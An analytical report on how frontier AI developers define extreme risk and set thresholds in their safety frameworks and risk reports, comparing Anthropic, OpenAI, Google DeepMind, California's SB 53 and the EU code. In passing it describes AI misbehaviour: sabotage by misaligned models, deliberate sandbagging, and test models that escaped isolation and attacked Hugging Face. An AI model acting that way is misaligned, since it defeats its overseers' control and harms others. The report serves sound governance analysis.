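# How frontier AI developers define extreme risk, and whether their own thresholds can show that a model avoids it

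## What a risk report claims and the steps behind the claim

Frontier AI developers build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Since 2023 these companies have published documents about the chance that their models contribute to very large harms, such as a biological weapon, a crippling cyberattack, or an AI system working against the people who run it. They variously call these catastrophic risks, severe harms, systemic risks or critical harms. This report uses "extreme risk" to cover all of them.

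A risk report ends in a rating. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, rates the extreme risk from the company's models threat by threat, and every rating is low or very low. Anthropic chose the threats and rated its own models, so how far a reader can trust the ratings depends on how the company reached them.

### Risk, and what is left of it after safeguards

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, most simply by multiplying the two. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that kills 5,000 people has an expected toll of five deaths, the same as an accident that is certain to kill five. People who work on extreme risk worry mostly about the first kind of accident. Part of the reason, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), is that the harms could be instantaneous or irreversible, so a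 developer may have no time to react. The Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, also holds that a risk can be credible even if it is unlikely.

In the case of a biological weapon, the hazard is the dangerous thing itself, a pathogen that could spread and kill. A capability is something the model can do, such as talking a person with an undergraduate science degree through growing that pathogen. A safeguard is anything meant to keep that capability from causing harm, such as a classifier (a second program that reads the conversation and blocks the dangerous parts), a check on who the user is, or security that stops thieves from copying the model and running it without the filters. The risk left over with these safeguards in place is called remaining risk or, in some documents, residual risk.

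A very capable model can carry less remaining risk than a weaker model with no safeguards. The risk also depends on how people use the model. One threat in the February report is sabotage, meaning that an AI model inside an organisation tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic would consider serious sabotage very unlikely if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people reviewed what they did. It would consider serious sabotage highly plausible if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight. Anthropic also estimates that if sabotage raised the probability of a global catastrophe by half, the expected harm from sabotage would be about half the expected harm from the catastrophe itself.

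By August 2026, when Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 came out, the company had written the multiplication down. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, known online as thezvi, goes through it in *Anthropic Risk Report*. For misaligned models, roughly those whose reasoning goes against what their makers intended, Anthropic splits each source of risk into three factors:

R = p × H × u

Here p is the probability that the problem occurs, H is the expected harm if it does, and u is the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to stop. As a hypothetical example, if a problem has a 1% chance of occurring and would kill 10,000 people without safeguards, then safeguards that stop 90% of the harm reduce the expected deaths to 10. If the safeguards actually stop only half the harm, the expected deaths are 50 for the same model.

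Mowshowitz accepts the formula but calls it an accounting identity, and doubts that it is much use when nobody knows how to measure its parts. The complaint is fair. A nuclear engineer can often look up how frequently a component has failed. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that AI developers mostly cannot do the equivalent, and that their risk estimates are largely qualitative, with any numbers often coming from asking experts. Risk reports therefore end in a phrase like "very low" rather than a percentage.

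### Frameworks, system cards and risk reports

Developers publish three kinds of document that bear on extreme risk, and news coverage tends to blur them.

A safety framework is a standing policy in which a developer states which extreme risks it tracks, which model capabilities would worry it, and what it will do if a model reaches them. One example is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which has been in force since 8 July and is the ninth version since September 2023. Anthropic calls the policy voluntary. Its core is a table of capability thresholds, the company's planned safeguards, and recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

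A system card accompanies a particular model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, covers the tests that Anthropic ran on that model before release. Part of the case is a comparison with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. Anthropic judged Opus 5 no more capable overall than Fable 5 and found no new worrying traits. This is a sensible shortcut, but a mistake about Fable 5 could carry over to Opus 5.

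A risk report covers the whole company. Anthropic's February report assesses all of its models, including those that only its staff use, together with their safeguards. Anthropic plans to publish a new report every three to six months. For each threat, it discusses both the risk its models add to what other developers already pose (the marginal risk) and the risk if every developer had models and practices like its own.

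The difference between a system card and a risk report matters most for models that are never released. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August an internal "Model 2", which it has no plans to release. The model is somewhat more capable than Anthropic's Mythos 5 and had not gone through the full set of pre-release tests. Anthropic publishes system cards when it releases models, so Model 2 would not normally get one. Models that are released can also spend a long time in internal use first. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the public heard of it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues.

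### Where the practice came from

In May 2023, Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and many co-authors argued in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that developers should test whether a model has dangerous capabilities and whether it is inclined to use them for harm. They said developers should use the results when making decisions about training and release.

The first frameworks followed within months. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the concept in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy, in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research centre GovAI. OpenAI published a beta version of its own later that year. Anthropic's policy was based on an if-then commitment to put stricter safeguards in place if a model turned out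 to have a certain ability. This approach appeals to companies because they can agree to the rule before the ability exists and do not have to build expensive protections for a danger that may be years off.

In May 2024 sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. The signatories promised to set thresholds at which the severe risks from a model would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. The commitments largely let each company decide where to set its thresholds. By December 2025 METR had counted twelve published policies and found capability thresholds in all but three, those of Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA.

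It also proved harder than hoped to tell whether a model had passed a threshold. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its policy in February, it admitted that in some cases its models had clearly come close to a threshold and it could not tell whether they had passed it. On biology, its models now pass most of the tests that are quick and easy to run. Anthropic can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but it does not think the test results make a strong case that the risk is high either. An if-then rule is hard to apply when the results are this unclear. The current policy instead calls for analysis and a strong argument for safety, and Anthropic sets out its reasoning about its own models in risk reports.

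Anthropic describes its May 2025 report on its safeguards as a "proto-Risk Report". *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) followed that October. It assessed only the danger from misaligned models and was published with two reviews, one internal and one by METR. The February 2026 report was the first to cover the whole company.

### The chain of decisions

Suppose a developer announces that a model does not pose extreme risk. To get there, it had to make seven decisions.

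1. The developer sets a severity bar: how large a harm must be, in deaths, money or words, before it counts as extreme.
2. It chooses which harms of that size to track, and by what routes (threat models, in the jargon) a model could contribute to them.
3. For each route it writes a capability threshold, which describes what a model would have to be able to do before stronger safeguards are called for.
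4. It picks the tests, decides how hard to push the model in them, and decides what result would place the model below the threshold.
5. It decides which safeguards a model needs, and whether the ones it has built are good enough.
6. It reaches a verdict on how much risk remains and whether to accept it.
7. It decides who, if anyone, checks the verdict and what they get to see.

Anthropic's handling of known chemical and biological weapons illustrates most of the steps in the list. Its severity bar is "catastrophic", a word it uses in the plain sense rather than defining with a number. The route to harm is that a person or small group with limited resources obtains such a weapon with a model's help. A model reaches the threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background do this. In the February report, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had high levels of biology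 and chemistry knowledge and kept it under stronger protections, which include classifiers and the vetting of users who want an exemption from them. Claude Sonnet 4 had noticeably weaker abilities and got lighter protections. Anthropic judged the risk to be "very low but not negligible".

Companies use the word "threshold" at two points in this chain, which the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes. A model crosses an enabling capability threshold when it becomes capable enough to need closer scrutiny and stronger protection. An acceptable deployment threshold determines whether the model, with its safeguards on, may be released. A model can cross the first and still satisfy the second, so "the model crossed a threshold" may mean only that extra safeguards are now due.

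Early decisions limit later ones. If a developer leaves a harm off its list, it sets no threshold for that harm, and the verdict does not cover it, however good the testing was. For example, Mowshowitz finds it odd that Anthropic's August report still leaves cyberattacks out of its core threat models.

The final review of a risk report can be fairly limited. METR staff reviewed the August report's section on misaligned models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the report Anthropic had written. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions. The reviewers made minor edits after feedback from the company, but state that they changed none of their conclusions. They expect different terms for future reviews.

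### Meeting the criteria and being low in risk

Showing that a model meets its developer's criteria shows that the risk from the model is low only if the criteria are sound. The severity bar has to cover the harms that matter, the list of routes to those harms has to be complete enough, the threshold has to sit below the point where the danger begins, and the tests and safeguards have to work as described.

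Anthropic states one of these assumptions explicitly. The August report's argument about misaligned models rests on eight numbered claims, the seventh of which is "Threat modeling is sufficient". Mowshowitz rejects this claim because he does not accept that addressing the eight specific pathways to disaster listed in the report also addresses everything else.

Criteria can also be too strict. If a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, Mowshowitz expects the developer to rewrite the threshold or find another way around it.

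Whether a model passes can depend on the threshold's wording alone. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover AI that can "significantly help" the people who might build them. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic accepts in the August report that its models may give significant uplift (a real boost to a person's chances of success) to the relevant threat actors, but finds that they do not meet the new threshold. That finding would have been much harder to defend under the old wording. There may be good reasons for the narrower threshold, but adopting it did not make the models any less able to help those actors.

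A risk report's criteria can be reasonable even when its facts are wrong. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and converse with its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging, so nobody noticed. Anthropic published its February ratings during this period and had not considered the platforms as a possible source of risk.

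Anthropic later used one of its own models to review the transcripts, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Nearly all came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the other 62, along with a sample of the test conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, but it now rates the risk its models posed in February as low, rather than the very low it had published. The two positions seem compatible, because the company also concluded that other gaps of this kind, still unknown to it, were more likely than it had thought, and the lack of misuse in one set of transcripts is only weak evidence about those.

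A rating can also be correct and still lack support. The February report's section on automated research covers the threat that AI could speed up technical fields fast enough to upset the balance of power. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says the reviewers do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion about this threat. Among other things, they object to the weight Anthropic put on a survey about use of the model, given its small sample and the way it framed the questions. The risk may still be very low, but the report gives an outsider little reason to believe that it is.

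Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that developers may differ widely over what good risk assessment looks like. It would prefer third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are adequate. GovAI observes that risk reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

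## How severe a harm must be to count as extreme

A finding of low risk covers only harms above the developer's severity threshold, and these thresholds vary widely. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the threshold at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California law, which OpenAI must also follow, sets it at more than 50 people or more than $1 billion. Anthropic's policy gives no general number.

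### What each document counts

OpenAI uses the term "severe harm", which it measures in "thousands" of people or "hundreds of billions" of dollars. These quantities are loose, but they are hard to read as less than about 2,000 people or $200 billion.

A capability must pass five tests before OpenAI tracks it closely. The severity test requires that at least one plausible scenario end in severe harm. OpenAI must also be able to name a plausible route from the capability to the harm, and to measure the capability. The outcome must be "net new", meaning that nobody could bring it about at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021. Finally, the harm must be immediate or have no feasible remedy. OpenAI drew partly on Meta's framework for these tests.

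The last two tests exclude some very large harms. Suppose an attack would kill 5,000 people, but a terrorist group could have carried it out just as cheaply in 2021. The attack is severe, but OpenAI would have no reason to track a capability because of it. The tests also exclude harms of any size that build up slowly enough for people to fix them.

This definition dates from April 2025 and may change. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework. It had concluded that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached a critical level of cybersecurity ability, and another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no new framework between 7 October and 9 November 2026, so the April 2025 definition still seems to apply.

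Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), by contrast, uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning" to refer to the most severe potential harms from advanced AI. Its two examples are existential threats (threats to humanity's survival) and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic expressly declines to adopt any legal definition.

The policy is more specific about individual threats. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic means weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19, which killed millions of people. Sabotage must irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. For existing chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic writes only of "serious potential for catastrophic damages". A small group with a known chemical weapon could hardly threaten humanity's survival, so "catastrophic" presumably means something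 smaller there, but Anthropic does not say how much smaller.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses two words to grade harm, "severe" and "significant." Its main thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, mark the point at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.1, published in April 2026, added a lower set, called Tracked Capability Levels, intended to identify significant risks that could appear in less capable models.

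California's definition is much more concrete. The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. According to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law*, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The model has to cause the harm by enabling the creation of weapons, committing serious crimes or escaping its developer's control.

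OpenAI's threshold is therefore about 40 times California's for casualties and 200 times California's for financial damage. California treats 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage as equally severe, which works out to $20 million per person. On the low readings above, OpenAI treats 2,000 casualties and $200 billion in damage as equally severe, or $100 million per person. Relative to its casualty threshold, OpenAI's damage threshold is about five times higher than California's. This matters most for cyberattacks, which usually cost money rather than lives. An attack that did $50 billion in damage and caused no casualties would reach 50 times California's threshold but only a quarter of OpenAI's.

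The European Union's AI Act and its accompanying code of practice use the term "systemic risk". Developers that follow the code write a "Safety and Security Framework". In one such framework, hosted by METR (2025), systemic risk includes any foreseeable risk of "large-scale harm" to people's health and safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This wording, which comes from the framework and not the Act, is much broader than California's, because a model could do large-scale harm to fundamental rights without injuring anyone or damaging any property.

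### One company, two bars

OpenAI uses both the high bar and the low one. In May 2026 it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets the California law and the European code. This document covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks. In the newer document, OpenAI warns that the Preparedness Framework "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk".

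The legal document's definition covers serious injuries, as California's does, although its numerical clause mentions deaths but not serious injuries. OpenAI introduces that clause as one example of what the definition includes, and states elsewhere in the document that "systemic" risks cover everything California calls catastrophic.

OpenAI kept the same capability thresholds for biology and chemistry even though the legal document's bar for harm is 40 times lower. The document's middle tier is a model that gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, which is almost word for word the "High" threshold in the Preparedness Framework. The top tiers for biology and chemistry and for cyberattacks also repeat the older "Critical" thresholds almost word for word.

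Leaving the thresholds unchanged could be reasonable. A novice who can make a known pathogen might kill 60 people or 6,000, so the same ability could be the right warning sign for both. The argument is weaker for cyberattacks. A model in the lowest cyber tier may already give material technical help to live operations that use known attack methods. Such an operation could plausibly do $1 billion of damage, but far less than $200 billion. If OpenAI could move the severity bar this far without changing the thresholds, the bar probably had little influence on where they were set.

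Anthropic has similarly split its documents. Shortly before the California law took effect on 1 January 2026, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy that law. Its Responsible Scaling Policy remains in place and describes what the company thinks best practice should be, even where this differs from the law. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, which Anthropic's risk reports leave out of their core threat models.

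Anthropic's risk reports belong to its voluntary policy, so when Anthropic rates a catastrophic risk as "very low" in one, "catastrophic" has the plain meaning it has in that policy. The rating is not an estimate of the chance that a model will help to kill more than 50 people, which is a threshold in California law. That chance may also be low, but Anthropic would have to argue that separately.

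### Two incidents

Suppose criminals use an AI model to take over a chemical plant's control systems and cause an explosion that kills 60 people and destroys $2 billion of property. A second, similar attack on a larger plant kills 3,000 people. Each attack is over within a day, and the criminals could not have carried out either without the model.

| Document | What sets the bar | 60 deaths and $2 billion | 3,000 deaths |
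|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or economic damage of "hundreds of billions of dollars" | No | Yes |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident | Yes | Yes |
| California's SB 53, as summarised by Bloomberg Government | Death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion of property damage, by certain routes | Yes | Yes |
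| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", as examples | Almost certainly not | Unclear |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | "severe" harm, with "significant" harm as a lower tier | The words alone do not settle it | Probably "severe" |
| Policy hosted by METR | "large-scale harm" to health, safety, security, rights or society | Arguable | Probably |

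The smaller incident falls far below OpenAI's threshold. Its 60 deaths are 3% of 2,000, and its $2 billion in damage is 1% of $200 billion. Under the California law, either the deaths or the damage alone would be enough for it to count.

The kind of damage can also matter. If most of the $2 billion came from lost trade while the plant was shut, a lawyer could dispute whether it was property damage under California law. OpenAI's high bar refers to economic damage, which includes lost trade. The deaths in this example are enough to meet California's definition, but a cyberattack that only stops businesses from working might cause no deaths, and whether it met the definition could then depend on whether lost trade counts as property damage.

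Whether a harm counts also depends on how it happens. If 60 hospital patients died because their doctors trusted a model's wrong advice about a dose, the toll would be above 50. But according to Bloomberg Government's summary, this would not be a catastrophic risk under the law, because nobody made a weapon and the model neither committed a crime nor escaped anyone's control.

It is unclear whether the larger incident meets Anthropic's definition. Most people would call an explosion that killed 3,000 people a catastrophe, but Anthropic's two examples point to something far bigger. The answer might depend on what followed the explosion. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people and led to two wars, so they arguably destabilised global systems. An industrial disaster with the same death toll might change little outside its own country, so a reader needs to know more than the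 number of deaths to apply the definition.

Anthropic's COVID-19 comparison concerns how much harm a weapon could do. If terrorists released a new pathogen and doctors contained it after 3,000 deaths, the weapon might still meet Anthropic's description because it could have killed millions.

Outsiders can check a numerical bar more easily than a word like "catastrophic", which is an advantage when the company applying the bar also made the model. The company has an incentive to interpret the word narrowly, and it can do so after seeing the test results. With a numerical bar, it can still misjudge how many people would die, but it cannot easily change how many deaths are enough to meet the bar.

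But for some of the threats that worry developers most, nobody knows how to estimate the casualties. OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement, where AI systems speed up AI research, because a rapid acceleration "could have hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences". No one can derive a figure like 2,000 deaths from that, so OpenAI has judged that the consequences could be severe enough, much as Anthropic would when applying its definition in words. Google DeepMind includes automated AI research because, if badly managed, it could reduce society's ability to deal with AI risks of every kind, which also can't be converted into a number of deaths.

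Sabotage is similar. If a model secretly tampered with its successor's training, there would be no immediate deaths or property damage. Anthropic's wording covers this directly because it counts a higher chance of a later catastrophe as the harm. A numerical definition can cover it only if someone forecasts the deaths that might follow.

The differences also make it hard to compare companies. Two developers could both announce that their models pose an acceptable level of extreme risk when one means a risk of dozens of deaths and the other a risk of thousands. METR lists policies from four more developers, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, alongside those of the three discussed here.

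### Harms that add up

Because of California's single-incident clause, a harm can meet OpenAI's bar, which looked 40 times higher, and still fall short of California's. Suppose that criminals use a model in 100 separate attacks over a year, and each attack kills 30 people. The total is 3,000 deaths, the same as in the larger explosion. No single attack kills more than 50 people, so none meets California's bar. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no single-incident clause, so the 3,000 deaths together meet its bar of "thousands". They also meet its requirement that harm be immediate or beyond remedy, since nobody can remedy a death.

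The same reasoning partly applies to financial losses. Five hundred cyberattacks that each cost $500 million would total $250 billion, which is above OpenAI's high bar even though no single attack reaches $1 billion. OpenAI's last test is harder to meet here, because people can patch software and compensate victims between attacks. OpenAI could argue that the harm was neither sudden nor beyond remedy.

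OpenAI seems to worry about harms that accumulate across many incidents. One of its stated concerns about models with "High" cyber ability is that they could automate existing kinds of cyberattack and greatly increase their volume. For biology and chemistry, it refers to the "likelihood and frequency" of terror events.

There are decent reasons to require a single incident. Investigators can study one event and work out what a model contributed to it. Without some such limit, almost any product with hundreds of millions of users would eventually be linked to more than 50 deaths, and the definition would no longer single out the worst risks. The requirement also keeps "catastrophic" close to its ordinary meaning.

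Whether a harm meets a threshold for a single incident depends on what counts as one incident. Suppose a model finds a flaw in a widely used program, and over the next month criminals exploit it at 1,000 hospitals, with losses of $2 million at each. The total loss of $2 billion is above California's threshold for financial damage if the attacks count as one incident, but none of them comes close if each is counted separately. AI could make this a practical problem, because once a model has worked out how to carry out an attack, it can repeat it with little extra effort.

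Some harms can't be traced to a single incident. Influence campaigns, for example, can wear down trust in elections over several years. OpenAI's legal document still lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, including campaigns that undermine democratic processes. It can do this because the numerical clause in its definition is only an example. A developer that used the 50-death rule as its entire definition would struggle to include such campaigns.

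### Whether a high bar is a good idea

OpenAI defends its high bar by arguing that the most severe risks should get attention in proportion to their size. Anthropic similarly wants to keep its policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, rather than expand it to meet every legal obligation.

A severe harm can deserve more attention than a more likely but smaller one. Suppose that each year a model without safeguards adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million people and a 5% chance of an attack that kills 100. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year from the pandemic and five from the attack. A safety team that spent most of its time on the attack because it is more likely would be making a serious mistake.

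The strictness of the required response is another reason to reserve "extreme" for very severe harms. If a model reaches one of OpenAI's "Critical" thresholds, the company's policy is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. This seems proportionate for a model that could help someone create a disease that kills millions. A company would be much less willing to accept the same rule for every harm that might kill a few dozen people, and might look for ways around it if it did.

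Suppose the safeguards cut the chance of the pandemic to 1 in 100 million but do nothing about the smaller attack. The pandemic's expected toll falls from 1,000 deaths a year to 0.1, while the attack's stays at five. Nearly all of the remaining expected harm now comes from an attack too small to count as severe under OpenAI's definition. The company could truthfully report that the risk of severe harm was very low, and a reader could easily take this to mean that the model was unlikely to help kill anyone. The high bar helped the team decide what to work on first, but once that work has succeeded, it is a poor measure of how dangerous the model is.

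A developer may also use the definition to drop a harm it once took seriously. OpenAI tracked persuasion in its first framework but stopped tracking it in the 2025 version, explaining that persuasion risks do not fit its criteria, which rest on a specific definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, finds this unconvincing. He agrees that many aspects of persuasion need a society-wide response, but he does not think this relieves OpenAI of responsibility. He points to the old "Critical" threshold for persuasion, which described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief.

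His argument is stronger, at least for the extreme case. A model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything might contribute to thousands of deaths. OpenAI's position is more plausible for everyday cases, such as slightly more effective political advertising. A severity bar should be able to separate the two, but OpenAI removed the whole category. A year later, it had to address manipulation again in its legal document, where it describes its approach as exploratory.

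The break-in at Hugging Face shows what can happen below the threshold for extreme harm. OpenAI was testing two models in an isolated environment when the models escaped, connected to the internet and attacked Hugging Face. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that it had failed to secure and monitor its testing. He brought the case under public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI responded that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

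A break-in at one company is far less severe than thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it was serious enough to help prompt OpenAI to change its safety practices. It is also evidence about larger harms, because a model that can escape from a test and attack a company might do much worse with a different target. Even a developer that cares only about the worst risks would therefore be unwise to ignore incidents below its high threshold.

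Developers can reply that they handle smaller harms elsewhere. OpenAI says its wider safety work covers many risks below the severity threshold. Anthropic points to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society, and Google has a broader set of responsibility practices. These efforts may reduce harm, but a rating that covers only harms above the threshold doesn't show how much risk remains below it.

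A better solution is to have more than one bar, as Google DeepMind now does for some risks. A model that reaches the lower tier, a Tracked Capability Level, must go through a proportionate assessment of its remaining risk. Google DeepMind reserves its full safety case (a structured argument that the model is safe enough) for the higher Critical levels. This approach counts "significant" harms without treating them as the worst imaginable. So far the lower tier exists only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and for the risks from automated AI research and misaligned models. Cyberattacks and harmful manipulation have only the "severe" tier. A finding that a model is below every level therefore covers "significant" harms from biological weapons but only "severe" harms from cyberattacks.

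## Which kinds of harm are included and which are left out

Developers may not assess a harm even if it meets their severity threshold, because they also use other criteria to choose what to track. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish these criteria, which look sensible but lead to different results. Cyberattacks are one of OpenAI's three main categories, while Anthropic's risk reports have no section on people using its models for cyberattacks.

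### How Anthropic and OpenAI choose

In an appendix to its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic gives priority to threats that combine high potential damage with high likelihood. It relates this priority to the total expected damage from all potential harms.

Anthropic sometimes makes rough estimates of this sum and otherwise reasons informally. The appendix contains no estimates, so an outsider can't check the ranking.

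Anthropic also wants AI to play a clear role in the threat, beyond what other technologies and circumstances already make possible. Sabotage by an AI model easily meets this criterion because the model itself carries out the sabotage. A truck bombing probably doesn't, because a chatbot adds little to what a bomber can already find out.

Anthropic also uses history as a criterion, giving lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or have done less damage in the past, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change the pattern. Chemical and biological weapons would rank low on history alone, because terrorists have rarely used them and the best-known case, the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway, killed about a dozen people. They are presumably on Anthropic's list because AI could supply the expertise that most would-be attackers lack.

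Finally, a threat gains priority if work on it would help with other threats, or if it would strike with little warning. Anthropic chose sabotage partly because it expects early experience with the problem to help with later risks.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the five criteria described earlier: a risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. A capability that meets all five becomes a Tracked Category, with established tests and safeguards. OpenAI also has Research Categories for capabilities that could lead to severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria. These include nuclear and radiological capabilities, long-range autonomy, and sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. OpenAI is still developing threat models and tests for these categories.

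OpenAI and Anthropic treat harms that are hard to see coming in nearly opposite ways. OpenAI leaves capabilities it can't measure off its main list, while Anthropic gives higher priority to threats it expects to come with little early warning. Anthropic calls the threat from novel chemical and biological weapons "inherently uncertain", but still gives it a section and a rating.

Ease of measurement also affects what Anthropic tests, though. Anthropic defines the threat from automated research to include fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development. But in version 3.0 of its policy, it limited its tests to AI research for now, partly because that field is easier to assess. A model that greatly sped up weapons design but was mediocre at AI research could do badly on those tests and still be dangerous.

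The same policy requires Anthropic to state its selection criteria in every risk report and to cover, at a minimum, four named threats. Anthropic can use the criteria to add other threats, but it would have to change the policy to remove one of the four.

### Who tracks what

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, compared the frameworks that developers had in force in 2025. The last three rows of this table rely on its comparison.

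| Developer | Document | Main domains |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Risk Report, February 2026 | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI models; automated research |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Biological and chemical capabilities; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misaligned models (exploratory) |
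| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, July 2025 | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological weapons |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Malicious use, including chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks; loss of control |

Meta selects threats using four criteria that closely match OpenAI's but omit the requirement that a risk be measurable. Google DeepMind says it based its choice on "early research" into where future models were most likely to cause severe harm, and the Institute found no formal method behind that choice. The Institute also found no formal process at xAI and no published framework from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

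The European code of practice is a useful comparison because companies did not choose the risks it lists. Developers that sign it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Of the five companies, only Google DeepMind covers all four in its own framework, and only if its exploratory work on misaligned models counts as loss of control.

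### Persuasion

Persuasion was one of four categories in OpenAI's framework, each with its own scale from low to critical, until the company dropped it in 2025. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse such as influence operations.

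OpenAI's announcement doesn't identify which of the five tests persuasion fails. It may well fail the last one, because a propaganda campaign usually takes months to work and other people can respond to it. Much of the harm is also not net new, since propaganda existed long before 2021. Measurability seems a weaker explanation, since OpenAI had already written a graded scale for persuasion. If the only problem had been a lack of good ways to measure it, the new Research Categories would have been an obvious place for persuasion.

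Anthropic gave a different reason for leaving persuasion out. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 policy that highly persuasive models might be a risk, but concluded after consulting experts that the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood" to include. This is a reason to do more research and leaves open how large the danger is. Still, before Anthropic finished Claude Mythos Preview's system card in April 2026, it gave outside groups access to the model to test it in several risk areas, including harmful manipulation.

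In *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, published by Future of Being Human, Andrew Maynard, who studies how organisations deal with risk, criticises OpenAI's decision. He compares safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. (He wrote an earlier draft with Claude Fable 5, a model from one of these companies, then rewrote it himself.) He accepts that OpenAI's other measures against persuasion are real, but argues that they are discretionary. OpenAI stopped publishing thresholds for persuasion and promising responses in advance, and outsiders lost the dated record of how its thinking changed.

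Maynard sees little evidence that the risk had suddenly grown by May 2026, when manipulation returned in OpenAI's legal document. He thinks the difference was that regulators had begun to influence the list.

This explains well enough why manipulation came back, but it is weaker evidence that OpenAI was wrong to remove it. OpenAI could consistently hold that manipulation deserves a public account but is less severe than harms that kill thousands of people. Google DeepMind's framework is stronger evidence against the exclusion, because it includes a threshold for harmful manipulation and so shows that a developer can write one.

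### Cyberattacks

Anthropic never made cyberattacks a formal category in its policy, but it used to list them as a capability under "active assessment". Version 3.0 removed the references to cyberattacks in February 2026, along with those to radiological and nuclear risks. GovAI found no explanation in the policy and guessed that Anthropic had come to see these risks as unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. None of the changes that Anthropic lists for versions 3.1 to 3.3 adds a cyber threat model.

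The February risk report gives only a general reason for limiting the threats it covers, which is that studying a few well is better than studying many thinly. It mentions cyberattacks as a subject for Anthropic's threat intelligence team, which investigates how people misuse the company's models.

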